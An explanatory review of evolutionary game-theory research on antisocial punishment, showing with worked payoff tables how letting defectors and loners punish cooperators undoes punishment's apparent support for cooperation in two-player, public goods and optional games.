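# Does antisocial punishment prevent punishment and cooperation from evolving together, and what restores them?

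## What is antisocial punishment, and why did it threaten a leading explanation of cooperation?

Antisocial punishment means accepting a loss to harm someone who has cooperated. In the study of how cooperation evolves, cooperating means accepting a loss so that others benefit, and defecting means taking the benefit without accepting the loss. Prosocial punishment, the more familiar kind, means accepting a loss to harm a defector. Spiteful punishment means accepting a loss to harm everyone, whatever they did.

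Cooperation is hard to explain because a defector among cooperators does better than they do. From the 1990s, many researchers offered prosocial punishment as part of the answer, because defection no longer gives an advantage if cooperators punish defectors. They modelled this with evolutionary game theory, which treats behaviours as strategies in a game and tracks which strategies spread when individuals inherit or copy those with the highest payoffs. Most of these models left out antisocial punishment. Rand and Nowak (2011) included it in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games* and found that punishment then no longer increased cooperation.

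### Two games in which defection pays

The simplest model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. Armao's Harvard mathematics thesis, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics, Cooperation, and Costly Punishment* (2009), gives a player's payoffs as follows.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | −c |
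| Defect | b | 0 |

Defecting earns b instead of b − c if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −c if the other player defects. Either way, a player earns c more by defecting, so two self-interested players both defect and get nothing, although each would have earned b − c if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

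The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of n players decides whether to put an amount c into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by r and divides it equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed. If x players contribute, everyone receives rcx/n, and each contributor has given up c. Hauser, Nowak and Rand, in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, simulate groups of five with r = 3 and c = 1. Each contribution then grows to 3 units and gives every member 0.6, so a contributor puts in 1 unit and gets back 0.6 from it.

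| Contributors among the other four | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Defecting earns a player 0.4 more in every row. In general the gap is c(1 − r/n), so defecting earns more whenever r is smaller than n. Yet each player earns 2 if all five contribute and nothing if all five defect. This game is compulsory, meaning everyone must play, whereas in an optional game a player may decline and take a fixed payoff instead.

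### What a fine changes

In a second stage, after seeing who contributed, each player may pay a cost γ to impose a fine β on another player. Hauser and colleagues set γ at 0.3 and β at 1. No player receives the fine. *Punish or perish?*, Sigmund's review of research on cooperation and punishment in humans, describes laboratory versions in which the experimenter collects the fine and charges the punisher a fee.

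Suppose four of the five players are punishing cooperators, who contribute and fine anyone who does not, and the fifth player defects. She has 2.4 before the fines and −1.6 after four fines of 1, whereas contributing would have given her 2. Each punisher ends up with 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1. A single punisher would have been enough to leave her worse off than if she had contributed, because one fine of 1 is more than the 0.4 she saves by defecting. In general, m punishers make defection unprofitable when mβ exceeds c(1 − r/n).

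Experiments supported the idea. In studies by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, which Sigmund reviews, contributions fell from round to round when players could not punish, but rose to almost 100% when they could, even when players knew that they would never meet the same partner twice.

However, fines deter defection only when enough people impose them. A lone punisher in a group with four defectors contributes 1, gets back 0.6, and spends 1.2 on punishing, so she ends with −1.6. The four defectors in her group each end with −0.4, and defectors in groups without a punisher end with 0. Because the punisher earns the least, her strategy dies out.

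Armao calculates the tipping point for the two-player game. Punishing cooperators earn more than defectors once their share of the population exceeds (γ + c)/(γ + β), which is below 1 only if the fine β is larger than the cost of cooperating c. With c = 1, γ = 1 and β = 3, the tipping point is one half. Punishers spread above that share and defectors spread below it, so a population of either type can keep the other out. This doesn't explain how punishers first became common. Hauert and colleagues proposed an answer in 2007, using a game that players could choose not to join.

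### The second-order free rider problem

Cooperators who never punish can outcompete punishing cooperators, even when defectors cannot. Take a group with three punishing cooperators, one plain cooperator and one defector. The defector gets 2.4 − 3 = −0.6, and the punishers get 1.1 each. The plain cooperator gets 1.4, the highest payoff in the group, because she contributes as much as the punishers but spends nothing on punishment. She is a second-order free rider, a player who benefits from others' punishment without sharing its cost.

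If another contributor replaces the defector, all five players earn 2. The punishers have nobody to punish, so they earn the same as plain cooperators, and the shares of the two types change only by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. In Sigmund's account, plain cooperators become more common by luck, and they also gain a little on the punishers each time a few defectors turn up. Eventually there are too few punishers to hold defectors back, and defectors displace both kinds of cooperator.

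Antisocial punishment is also vulnerable to second-order free riding. *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012) treats antisocial punishers, who defect and punish cooperators, as neutral towards plain defectors while no other strategy is present. Once cooperators appear, both types gain equally from the harm to cooperators, but only the punishers give up some of their own payoff to inflict it. Second-order free riding is therefore no reason to include prosocial punishment in a model and leave antisocial punishment out.

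Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, list three ways in which social scientists had dealt with second-order free riders, and they accept none of them. Some assumed that a state or other institution does the punishing, which doesn't explain how people cooperated before there were states. Others assumed that punishing has no cost, but even the smallest cost brings the problem back. A few assumed that people punish those who fail to punish, those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd find this logically sound but doubt that people behave that way.

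Their own solution relies on conformism. People in their model copy partly the most successful behaviour and partly the most common. Where nearly everyone cooperates and punishes, people defect only by mistake, with a small probability e. Punishers then rarely have to punish, and a slight tendency to follow the majority outweighs what they lose by doing so. The weight on conformism, on a scale from 0 to 1, has to exceed roughly eγ/β. With γ = 0.3, β = 1 and e = 0.01, this threshold is 0.003. Without punishment, the weight would have to exceed one half to sustain cooperation. Sigmund's reservation is that conformism helps whatever is already widespread, so it also makes it harder for punishers to spread among defectors.

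### How the models let strategies spread

How much drift matters depends on how a modeller represents evolution. The simplest choice is the replicator equation, which describes a population so large that chance plays no part. If x is the share of players who use a strategy, f is their average payoff, and F is the average payoff in the whole population, then the share changes at the rate x(f − F). It therefore grows when the strategy earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. Armao prefers to read this as unsuccessful people copying successful ones. Two strategies with equal payoffs keep the same ratio indefinitely, so the modeller has to add neutral drift separately, as small disturbances to the shares.

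In a finite population, chance affects which strategies spread. Rand and Nowak, and later Hauser and colleagues, model this with the Moran process, which keeps the population size N fixed. At each step, one individual reproduces and another, picked at random, dies and is replaced by the offspring. (In social learning, the second individual copies the first one's strategy instead.) Individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce. In the version that Hauser and colleagues simulate, the chance of reproducing is proportional to the exponential of the payoff, so an individual who earns 1 unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to reproduce. With probability u, the mutation rate, the newcomer adopts a random strategy instead of inheriting one.

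A strategy reaches fixation when every member of the population uses it. A single mutant who earns the same as everyone else has a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N, or 1 in 100 when N = 100. Such mutants keep appearing, so plain cooperators will eventually replace punishing cooperators this way, even if no defectors appear to help them.

Many of the calculations use the low-mutation limit, which assumes that each new strategy dies out or takes over before the next one appears, so at most two strategies are present at once. The population spends nearly all its time in uniform states (all plain defectors, say, or all punishing cooperators) and occasionally moves from one to another. The modeller can calculate the share of time spent in each state from the fixation probabilities, which are the chances that a new strategy takes over. A long-run "frequency of cooperation" in such a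 model is a share of time calculated this way. Rand and Nowak consider the limit suited to genetic evolution and to the slow change of social norms.

Researchers consider higher mutation rates more fitting for short-term learning. When people often try strategies at random, all the strategies stay present together, a result called exploration dynamics. In the low-mutation limit, a strategy that earns very little soon disappears, so the model leaves out its lasting effects on others. Under exploration dynamics the strategy keeps coming back, and if it punishes cooperators, it keeps reducing their payoffs.

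### "Or anything else"

Theorists had reason to doubt that punishment has a special connection with cooperation long before anyone ran these comparisons. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) relied on the endless chain described above, in which people punish those who break a rule, those who fail to punish rule-breakers, and so on. This chain works the same way whatever the rule is, even if the rule has nothing to do with cooperation.

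Suppose the group of five has a rule that everyone must destroy 2 units of their own wealth, to nobody's benefit. A player who refuses saves 2 but loses 4, because each of the other four fines her 1, so she obeys. If she also faces fines for not punishing others, she will pay 0.3 to punish a rule-breaker rather than lose up to 4 herself. All five keep destroying their wealth, and none of them can gain by stopping alone. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* gives the real example of cultures in which people punish those who violate norms of sexual purity.

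A rule against contributing is even easier to uphold, because contributing already loses money. A lone contributor among four antisocial defectors loses 0.4 on her contribution and another 4 in fines.

Boyd and Richerson's result describes what punishment can keep stable once it is common. It does not show which of the many possible rules a population is likely to arrive at. Researchers interested in cooperation could accept the result and still hope that evolution would favour punishing defectors over the alternatives. According to the 2019 review *Punishment*, they were chiefly interested in the possibility that punishment promotes cooperation.

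### Why most models let players punish only defectors

Rand and Nowak give several reasons for the omission. Punishing a cooperator looks irrational, since the punisher gives up some of her own payoff to hurt someone whose contributions benefit her. It does not fit the hypothesis that punishment exists to support cooperation. Economists' theories of social preferences, in which people care about others' payoffs as well as their own, also predict that it will not happen. And in Western countries, where researchers had run most of the experiments, it was generally rare except as revenge by people who had been punished.

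Fining contributors makes a defector poorer, but it can still increase her lead over them, and evolution depends on relative payoffs. In the example, a defector among four contributors has 2.4. If she fines all four, she pays 1.2 and keeps 1.2, less than the 2 she would have had by contributing. But when the group has three contributors or fewer, fining them all costs her at most 0.9, while each of them loses 1, so her lead grows.

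Leaving out antisocial punishment also made the models much smaller. A strategy in a compulsory game specifies whether to contribute, whether to punish contributors, and whether to punish defectors, so there are eight possible strategies. Hauser and colleagues contrast this full set with a restricted set of three: plain cooperators, punishing cooperators and plain defectors. Because only cooperators can punish in the restricted set, a model that uses it cannot show whether punishment helps cooperators in particular or helps whoever uses it.

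Rand and Nowak acknowledge that there were exceptions before 2010, but it was evidence about people that made the restriction hard to defend. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter published experiments from many societies, and in some of these societies participants often punished high contributors. *The evolution of punishing institutions* (2020) states that there is no reason in advance to exclude antisocial punishment from a model. Dropping the restriction lets defectors punish at the same cost γ and with the same fine β as cooperators, which raises the question of whether cooperation still evolves.

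## How does punishing cooperators stop cooperation from evolving in games between two players?

David Rand, Joseph Armao, Mayuko Nakamaru and Hisashi Ohtsuki studied this question in the simplest case, a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after which each player can punish the other. They published their result in 2010 as *Anti-social punishment can prevent the co-evolution of punishment and cooperation*. Armao had set out the mathematics a year earlier in his thesis, where he credits the analysis to all four. The thesis covers very large populations in which anyone may meet anyone. The 2010 paper adds simulations on a lattice, a grid on which players meet only their neighbours.

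### Eight strategies and three equilibria

As in the compulsory group game, each strategy specifies whether to cooperate, whether to punish cooperators and whether to punish defectors, so there are eight strategies.

| Whom she punishes | If she cooperates | If she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | plain cooperator | plain defector |
| Defectors | punishing cooperator | selfish punisher |
| Cooperators | antisocial cooperator | antisocial defector |
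| Everyone | spiteful cooperator | spiteful defector |

A player's payoff from a meeting is the sum of up to four amounts. She gains b if the other player cooperates, and she loses c if she cooperates, γ if she punishes, and β if the other player punishes her.

Armao calls four of the strategies "illogical" because they harm their own kind: the selfish punisher, the antisocial cooperator and the two spiteful types. Three of the eight strategies are Nash equilibria when everyone uses them. These include plain defection, which is always an equilibrium, and cooperating while punishing defectors, which is one if the fine β is larger than the cost of cooperating, c, since a player who switched to defection would then lose more in fines than she saved.

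The third is antisocial defection, which qualifies whatever the costs. When everyone is an antisocial defector, there are no cooperators to punish, so being willing to punish them doesn't lower anyone's payoff, and everyone earns 0. A player who began to cooperate would lose c by cooperating and β by being punished. A policy of punishing cooperators is therefore consistent with self-interest as long as it deters everyone from cooperating, even though carrying out the punishment may look irrational.

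Drift can move a population away from any of the three equilibria. An evolutionarily stable strategy, once everyone uses it, drives out any rare alternative. Plain and antisocial defectors earn the same when they play among themselves, and so do plain and punishing cooperators, so neither member of a pair can drive out the other. Armao shows that the game has no evolutionarily stable strategy, even if players can choose among strategies at random.

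### Two tipping points

Armao then uses the replicator equation to model how the population changes. Suppose a share x of the population are punishing cooperators and the rest are plain defectors. In an average meeting, a punishing cooperator loses c + (1 − x)γ and a plain defector loses xβ. Both receive xb, which cancels out. The two losses are equal when x = (c + γ)/(γ + β), which is Armao's tipping point against plain defectors.

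Now suppose that the rest are antisocial defectors. Whenever the two types meet, each punishes the other, so each loses γ + β. A punishing cooperator has such a meeting with probability 1 − x and an antisocial defector with probability x. The punishing cooperators earn more when

x(γ + β) > c + (1 − x)(γ + β), which means x > (γ + β + c)/(2(γ + β)).

This second tipping point equals one half plus c/(2(γ + β)), so it is always above one half. When the two types are equally common, they lose equal amounts by punishing each other, but the cooperators also lose c by cooperating, so they need to be in the majority. With c = 1 and γ = 1, the tipping points are as follows.

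| Fine β | Share needed against plain defectors | Share needed against antisocial defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 99 | 0.02 | 0.505 |

A larger fine helps punishing cooperators a great deal against plain defectors, who never fine anyone. At β = 99, punishing cooperators can spread from a share of just over 2%. Against antisocial defectors, a larger fine hurts both sides, and even with a very large fine, punishing cooperators need a share of just over one half to spread.

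When the fine β is below c + γ (2 in the table), punishing cooperators need a smaller share against antisocial defectors than against plain defectors, because the fine is small relative to what antisocial defectors lose by imposing it. Armao's conclusion that antisocial defectors do better than plain ones against punishing cooperators therefore applies only to fines larger than c + γ.

These calculations allow only one kind of defector at a time. A mixture can be worse for cooperation, because plain defectors free-ride on the fines that antisocial defectors impose on cooperators. With β = 3, if nearly all defectors are antisocial, cooperators who punish must exceed 5/7 of the population (about 71%) before they earn more than the few plain defectors.

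### Why drift leads to defection and not back

Suppose punishing cooperators have somehow passed the tipping point and taken over. Plain cooperators can then drift in among them. A lone plain defector saves c by not cooperating and loses pβ on average in fines, where p is the share of cooperators who punish. She earns more than the cooperators once p falls below c/β. With c = 1, this threshold is one third when β = 3 and one ninth when β = 9. With a larger fine, the population has to drift further before defectors can enter, but nothing stops it from drifting that far.

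Plain defectors then take over. An antisocial defector who enters a population of plain cooperators saves c in each meeting but spends γ on punishment, so she gains only if γ is less than c.

A population of defectors also drifts between the plain and the antisocial kind, but cooperators cannot invade any mixture of the two, because a lone cooperator loses c when it meets a plain defector and c + β when it meets an antisocial one. Drift can therefore take the population from cooperation to defection but not back. Armao concludes that evolution always ends in a randomly changing mix of plain and antisocial defectors.

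He checked whether three or more strategies could coexist in a stable mixture. The equations have several equilibria with mixtures of this kind. He and his co-authors tested each equilibrium with 100,000 random sets of values for b, c, γ and β, all between 0 and 20, and found them all unstable, so the rest of his analysis compares strategies two at a time.

This collapse does not require antisocial punishment, however, because second-order free riders would cause it even if defectors could not punish. Under the replicator equation, antisocial defectors raise the barrier to the return of cooperation, provided that β exceeds c + γ. To show that antisocial punishment can determine whether players cooperate or defect, the four authors needed a setting in which cooperation evolved without it, and Nakamaru had already studied one.

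### When low scorers die and their opponents replace them

*The coevolution of altruism and punishment* (Nakamaru and Iwasa, 2006) compares two ways payoffs can affect evolution. In the fertility model, deaths are random and players with higher payoffs leave more offspring. In the viability model, players with lower payoffs are more likely to die, and survivors are equally likely to fill the gap.

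Armao's version of viability updating has four steps.

1. Pick one player at random.
2. Let her play against z opponents, also picked at random, and add up her payoffs.
3. Decide by chance whether she dies. The higher her total, the lower the probability.
4. If she dies, replace her with a copy of one of her z opponents, picked without regard to how well that opponent did.

(In social learning, she gives up her strategy and copies an opponent's.) The fourth step lets a player gain from harming an opponent, because the harm makes the opponent more likely to die and the player is one of the z candidates to take the opponent's place.

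In a population of plain defectors, everyone earns 0. Suppose a single selfish punisher appears, a defector who punishes defectors. She has z = 4 opponents and loses γ = 1 for punishing each of them, so she ends with −4. Each opponent loses β = 6 and ends with −6. She and her opponents all do worse than the rest of the population, but the rest of the population doesn't affect whether her strategy spreads. Her strategy gains a place when one of her opponents dies and she fills the gap, and it loses a place when she dies. Since her opponents are more likely to die than she is, selfish punishers spread.

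In general, selfish punishers spread among plain defectors when β is larger than zγ. Under the replicator equation they never spread, because a selfish punisher always earns less than a plain defector would in the same position. Nakamaru and Iwasa conclude that punishment is a form of spite, which is biologists' term for behaviour that harms both the actor and the recipient.

Armao's formula expresses the advantage precisely for weak selection, where payoffs have only a small effect on survival. Let A be the payoff matrix, with a row for a player's own strategy and a column for her opponent's. Swapping its rows and columns gives Aᵀ, which contains the opponent's payoffs. Viability updating then works like the replicator equation with zA − Aᵀ in place of A, so selection acts on z times what a player earns in a meeting, minus what her opponent earns. The table applies this to each act separately.

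| Act | Effect on the player's own payoff | Effect on the opponent's payoff | What it counts for under viability updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing | −γ | −β | β − zγ |
| Being punished | −β | −γ | γ − zβ |
| Cooperating | −c | +b | −(zc + b) |

Punishing benefits a player whenever the fine β exceeds zγ, where z is the number of opponents, regardless of whom the player punishes or whether that person later behaves differently. With γ = 1, the fine must exceed 4 when there are four opponents and 20 when there are twenty. Cooperating puts a player at a greater disadvantage than under the replicator equation, because the benefit b helps a competitor survive. As z grows, a player's own payoff outweighs everything else and the results approach those of the replicator equation.

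### Selfish punishers made room for cooperators, and spiteful defectors do not

Nakamaru and Iwasa modeled four strategies: plain cooperators, punishing cooperators, plain defectors, and selfish punishers. Nobody could punish a cooperator. In a population where anyone could meet anyone else, they found that selfish punishers helped cooperators evolve in the viability model but not in the fertility model. On a lattice, selfish punishers helped punishing cooperators spread in both models, while plain cooperators hindered their spread.

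Sekiguchi and Nakamaru (2008) explain the lattice results from this paper and an earlier one by Nakamaru and Iwasa (2005) in *空間構造と空白サイトを考慮した進化ゲーム*, a Japanese article on lattice games with empty sites. When the fine is large enough, punishment lowers the payoffs of nearby defectors, which makes room for cooperators to multiply. Whether punishing cooperators evolve on the lattice depends only on the size of the fine in the viability model, but also on the benefit b in the fertility model. In Sekiguchi and Nakamaru's own simulations, which allow empty sites that nobody can punish, the benefit matters in both models.

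An example with b = 4, c = 1, γ = 1, β = 6 and z = 4 shows how defectors who punish defectors help other players, and what happens once players can punish cooperators. In each row, a single mutant appears in a population where everyone else uses the same strategy. She spreads if her total is higher than that of an opponent who meets her.

| Everyone else | Mutant | Mutant's total | Total of an opponent who meets her | Does she spread? |
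|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain defectors | Selfish punisher | −4 | −6 | Yes |
| Selfish punishers | Punishing cooperator | −8 | −23 | Yes |
| Spiteful defectors | Punishing cooperator | −32 | −24 | No |
| Punishing cooperators | Spiteful cooperator | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| Spiteful cooperators | Spiteful defector | −12 | −20 | Yes |

The first two rows are possible in Nakamaru and Iwasa's model. Selfish punishers replace plain defectors, and then all players fine each other and each ends with −28. A player who cooperates escapes all the fines, which gains her far more than the 4 she gives up by cooperating. Cooperators who punish therefore spread from a single mutant, without having to pass a tipping point.

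Plain cooperators no longer undo this success, as they did under the replicator equation. When a defector appears among the cooperators, those who punish her gain on the second-order free riders who don't, because at this fine punishers gain more from punishing than they lose by it.

The third row shows what changes when defectors can punish cooperators as well. A player among spiteful defectors gains nothing by cooperating, because she pays to help her competitors and they still fine her.

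Punishing cooperators also cannot keep control of a population they have already taken over (see the last two rows). They can resist a single spiteful defector, who would end with −12 while her opponents have 1. But they cannot resist a spiteful cooperator, who gains an advantage by fining them and avoids their fines by cooperating. Once spiteful cooperators have taken over, everyone is fined whether or not they cooperate. There is then no reason to cooperate, so spiteful defectors replace the spiteful cooperators.

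Armao used Nakamaru and Iwasa's values of c = 1, γ = 1 and z = 4 to compare his results with theirs. They had divided the possible combinations of b and β into seven regions and found that in three of them, punishing cooperation was the only strategy that no single mutant could invade. With all eight strategies available, spiteful defection was the only such strategy in the same three regions. For b = 4, Armao's conditions give the following results.

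| Fine β | Strategies that resist every mutant, out of four | Strategies that resist every mutant, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.25 | plain defector | plain defector, antisocial defector |
| 2.25 to 4 | plain defector, punishing cooperator | plain defector, antisocial defector, punishing cooperator |
| Above 4 | punishing cooperator | spiteful defector |

The bottom row is the strongest evidence in the thesis that antisocial punishment matters. Both columns use the same game, fine and updating rule, and differ only in which strategies are permitted. In the middle row, cooperators who punish can still resist any single mutant, but cooperators who don't punish can drift in among them and then be replaced by defectors. This middle range shrinks as b increases and disappears at b = 11.

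Armao describes spiteful defection as stable in the long run when the fine is large, but his evidence does not quite establish this. Spiteful defectors and selfish punishers earn the same when no cooperators are present, so a population can drift from one to the other. In the example with β = 6, under weak selection, cooperators who punish could invade once selfish punishers made up more than about 35% of such a population. Selection resists this drift, because whenever a cooperator appears, spiteful defectors gain by fining her and selfish punishers don't. Comparing two strategies at a time cannot show how often the population would escape from spite, or for how long. Armao could not find this out by simulation either, because solving the full viability equations for eight strategies took more computing power than he and his colleagues had.

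### What "can prevent" covers

The thesis assumes that players meet once, know nothing of each other's past, cannot decline to play, and face the same γ and β whomever they punish. Under the replicator equation, defection wins in the long run at every combination of values. For viability updating, Armao divides the possible values into twelve regions. In eleven of them, either antisocial or spiteful defection resists a single mutant of any other strategy. In the twelfth, only plain defection does. Punishing cooperation resists any single mutant in two regions, but is never the only strategy to do so. The thesis does not analyse the eight strategies under fertility updating.

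The 2010 paper extends the result to lattices, where Nakamaru and Iwasa had found that punishment helped cooperators. As Hauser and colleagues summarize it, cooperative mutants cannot invade a population of defectors under viability updating once antisocial punishment is possible. This finding concerns how cooperation begins. Cooperators who are already common on a lattice can survive under some conditions in later models, such as the one in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017).

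Both the thesis and the lattice result concern pairs of players. Hauser and colleagues tested the same eight strategies in a compulsory public goods game, with mutation rates high enough to keep many strategies present together. Their result is easiest to explain in the two-player game, assuming every strategy is equally common. If the only strategies are plain cooperators, cooperators who punish defectors, and plain defectors, a third of the population fines defectors and nobody fines cooperators. Cooperators then earn more on average than defectors if β is larger than 3c + γ/2, or 3.5 when c and γ are both 1. With all eight strategies, half the population fines cooperators and half fines defectors. The fines cancel out, so cooperators earn less on average than defectors by exactly the cost of cooperating, as they would without punishment.

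Hauser and colleagues prove the equivalent result for groups in the limit where almost every newcomer picks a strategy at random. Their simulations of 100 players in groups of five agree with it over a wide range of lower mutation rates. Punishment increases cooperation with the restricted set of strategies but not with the full set. At one fairly high mutation rate, they also varied how strongly payoffs affect reproduction, from a tenth to ten times the usual strength, and again only the restricted set favoured cooperation. These results do not depend on viability updating, since in their model players with higher payoffs reproduce more and deaths are random.

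All of these models have a fixed list of strategies, and a single mutation can turn a player who never punishes into one who punishes cooperators at full strength. *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* suggests that this may matter. In that study of viability updating, players can contribute and punish to any degree, and offspring differ only slightly from their parents. Its mathematical analysis finds that cooperation does not evolve if all players are antisocial punishers from the start and cannot change. But the study also suggests, without testing it, that a population may never reach antisocial punishment if it begins with strong punishment of low contributors and mutations are small. Cooperation may then evolve as it does when nobody can punish cooperators.

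Players in these games cannot refuse to take part. Before 2010, the option to refuse was the leading explanation of how cooperators who punish could first become common. Rand and Nowak tested this explanation next, in an optional game with 24 strategies.

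## Why did voluntary participation stop protecting cooperation once everyone could punish?

In a compulsory game, a lone punishing cooperator among defectors earns less than anyone else, so punishment cannot get started. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, in *Via Freedom to Coercion* (2007), found that it can if players may decline to play. In their model, a player who declines, called a loner, receives a fixed payoff σ regardless of what others do. For example, a loner might gather mushrooms while others hunt together.

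The loner's payoff, σ, lies between 0, which everyone earns if all participants defect, and (r − 1)c, which everyone earns if they all contribute. Whether joining is better than abstaining therefore depends on what the others do. The game needs at least two participants, so if only one player in a group wants to join, everyone gets σ. James Fowler had argued in 2005 that the option to abstain lets punishment emerge, but in his model a single cooperator could play the game alone. Hauert and colleagues dropped that assumption and reached the same conclusion.

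### The cycle of cooperators, defectors and loners

This example uses the group game's earlier values (n = 5, r = 3, c = 1, γ = 0.3, β = 1), with a population of N = 100 and a loner's payoff of σ = 1. When everyone cooperates, each player earns 2. Defectors earn more than the cooperators around them, so they spread until everyone defects and earns 0. Loners still earn 1, so they replace the defectors.

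When most players are loners, few of the five in a group take part, and a contributor can get back more than she puts in. If only two take part, for example, her 1 unit grows to 3 and each of them receives 1.5. If both contribute, they earn 2 each, twice as much as a loner. Cooperators therefore spread, and more players join each game. Once four or more take part, a contributor again gets back less than she put in, defectors return, and the cycle starts over.

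Cooperators who punish defectors can break this cycle. They replace loners as easily as other cooperators do, because there are no defectors to punish and so both types earn the same payoff. Once they have taken over, defectors cannot displace them. Hauert and colleagues calculated how much time a population spends in each state in the limit of rare mutations.

| Version of the game | Punishing cooperators | Plain cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
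|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, nobody punishes | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Optional, some cooperators punish defectors | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Compulsory, some cooperators punish defectors | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Optional, some cooperators punish defectors and loners | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

The 72% in the second row follows from a few fixation probabilities. A single loner has about a 25% chance of taking over a population of defectors. A single defector has an 8% chance of taking over plain cooperators, and a single cooperator of either kind has a 7% chance of taking over loners. Only plain cooperators can replace punishing cooperators, and they do so by neutral drift, with a 1% chance of success. The population therefore spends most of its time with punishing cooperators. In the compulsory game, drift also replaces punishing cooperators with plain cooperators, but once defectors take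 over, there are no loners to replace them.

Hauert and colleagues also let punishing cooperators fine plain cooperators for failing to punish. This made little difference because, at low mutation rates, the two kinds of cooperator are rarely present together with defectors. Without a defector in the group, nobody can tell who would have failed to punish one.

Fining loners mattered much more, as the last row shows. A newcomer who fines loners loses payoff as soon as she appears, since nearly everyone she meets is a loner, and her chance of taking over falls from 7% to 0.5%. The two kinds of cooperator together dominate the population 64% of the time instead of 86%. The 2007 results were already a sign that the option to abstain worked best when loners were safe from punishment. In the model, loners and defectors could not punish anyone.

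### Three actions and 24 strategies

Rand and Nowak kept this game and removed the restriction. A player in their model cooperates, defects or abstains, and decides separately whether to punish each of three groups: cooperators, defectors and loners. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. The restricted set has four: plain cooperators, punishing cooperators, plain defectors and plain loners.

If s players in a group take part and x of them contribute, the game itself pays

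- rcx/s − c to a cooperator,
- rcx/s to a defector, and
- σ to a loner, or to everyone if s is less than 2.

Each player then loses β for every other member of her group who punishes her action, and γ for every other member whose action she punishes. In 12 of the 24 strategies, a player punishes others for the action she takes herself, as in the four strategies that Armao called illogical. Selection almost eliminates these 12.

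Rand and Nowak used the Moran process and calculated, in the low-mutation limit, the share of time that each strategy holds the population.

### How each group keeps out its successor

In the cycle, defectors threaten cooperators, loners threaten defectors, and cooperators threaten loners. With the restricted set, only cooperators can punish the type that threatens them, whereas all three types can with the full set.

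Suppose four defectors who punish loners share a group with one loner. Nobody contributes to the public good, so the defectors have 0, while the loner has 1. Each defector then pays 0.3 to fine the loner and ends with −0.3. The loner loses 4 in fines and ends with −3. Abstaining was worth 1 more than defecting before the fines, and is worth 2.7 less after them.

Loners can do the same to cooperators. In a group of two cooperators and three loners who punish them, each cooperator contributes 1 unit. Their 2 units become 6, which they share, so each nets 3 − 1 = 2. Three fines of 1 unit each reduce this to −1. Each loner pays 0.6 to fine both cooperators and keeps 0.4.

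| Group | Payoffs if nobody punishes | Payoffs if the majority punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Four cooperators, one defector | cooperators 1.4, defector 2.4 | cooperators 1.1, defector −1.6 |
| Four defectors, one loner | defectors 0, loner 1 | defectors −0.3, loner −3 |
| Three loners, two cooperators | loners 1, cooperators 2 | loners 0.4, cooperators −1 |

The fines reverse the order of payoffs in every row. Voluntary participation had protected cooperation because loners could replace defectors, and cooperators could then replace loners. Defectors who punish loners prevent the first replacement, and loners who punish cooperators prevent the second.

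Neither block is permanent, because loners who punish cooperators earn the same as plain loners when there are no cooperators. Plain loners can therefore replace them by drift, and cooperators can then replace the plain loners. The other two punishing populations are replaced in the same way, and the old cycle resumes much more slowly.

A new strategy also loses little by carrying the punishment that will protect it once it takes over. A defector who punishes loners can invade plain cooperators without fining anyone, because there are no loners to punish, and her descendants are already protected against loners when they take over. A defector who punishes cooperators, by contrast, would lose 1.2 from her payoff by fining the four cooperators in her group. A loner who punishes cooperators also has no one to punish while she displaces defectors, and neither does a cooperator who punishes defectors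 while she displaces loners.

### Cooperation falls back to a third

Rand and Nowak repeated the calculation for 100,000 randomly drawn sets of parameter values to check that the result did not depend on one set. They kept N = 100, n = 5 and c = 1, and drew r between 1 and 5, σ between 0 and (r − 1)c, γ between 0 and 5, and β between γ and 5γ. On average, populations divided their time as follows.

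| | Nobody punishes | Restricted set | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 34% | 87% | 34% |
| Defectors | 18% | 6% | 30% |
| Loners | 48% | 8% | 37% |

Punishment raises cooperation from 34% to 87% if only cooperators can use it, but the gain disappears entirely if everyone can. When everyone could punish, the population consisted of cooperators less than half the time in over 98% of the random parameter sets. Defectors also become more common and loners less common. Players are then worse off on average than if nobody could punish, because a population of defectors earns 0 while loners earn σ.

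Part of the contrast comes from how many strategies of each kind the modeller includes. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, point out that the restricted set is biased towards cooperation, because two of its four strategies cooperate and only one defects. If payoffs had no effect, cooperators would make up the population half the time with the restricted set and a third of the time with the full set, in which 8 of the 24 strategies cooperate. This bias explains only some of the 87% found with the restricted set, but the 34% found with the full set is almost exactly what chance would give.

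Strong fines make cooperating, defecting and opting out nearly interchangeable. Cooperators, defectors and loners can all defend themselves by punishing, and they all lose these defences through neutral drift, which does not depend on payoffs. A population therefore stays in each state for about the same time, however productive cooperation is.

### When cooperation still does well

Cooperation remains common in a small part of the model's parameter range, where r is high and fines are very weak. Among the parameter sets in which cooperators held the population more than 65% of the time, the average fine β was 0.11, compared with 7.45 across all sets. Rand and Nowak also changed each parameter slightly, one at a time, in 10,000 random sets. In a large majority, r had the greatest effect on the ratio of cooperation to antisocial punishment.

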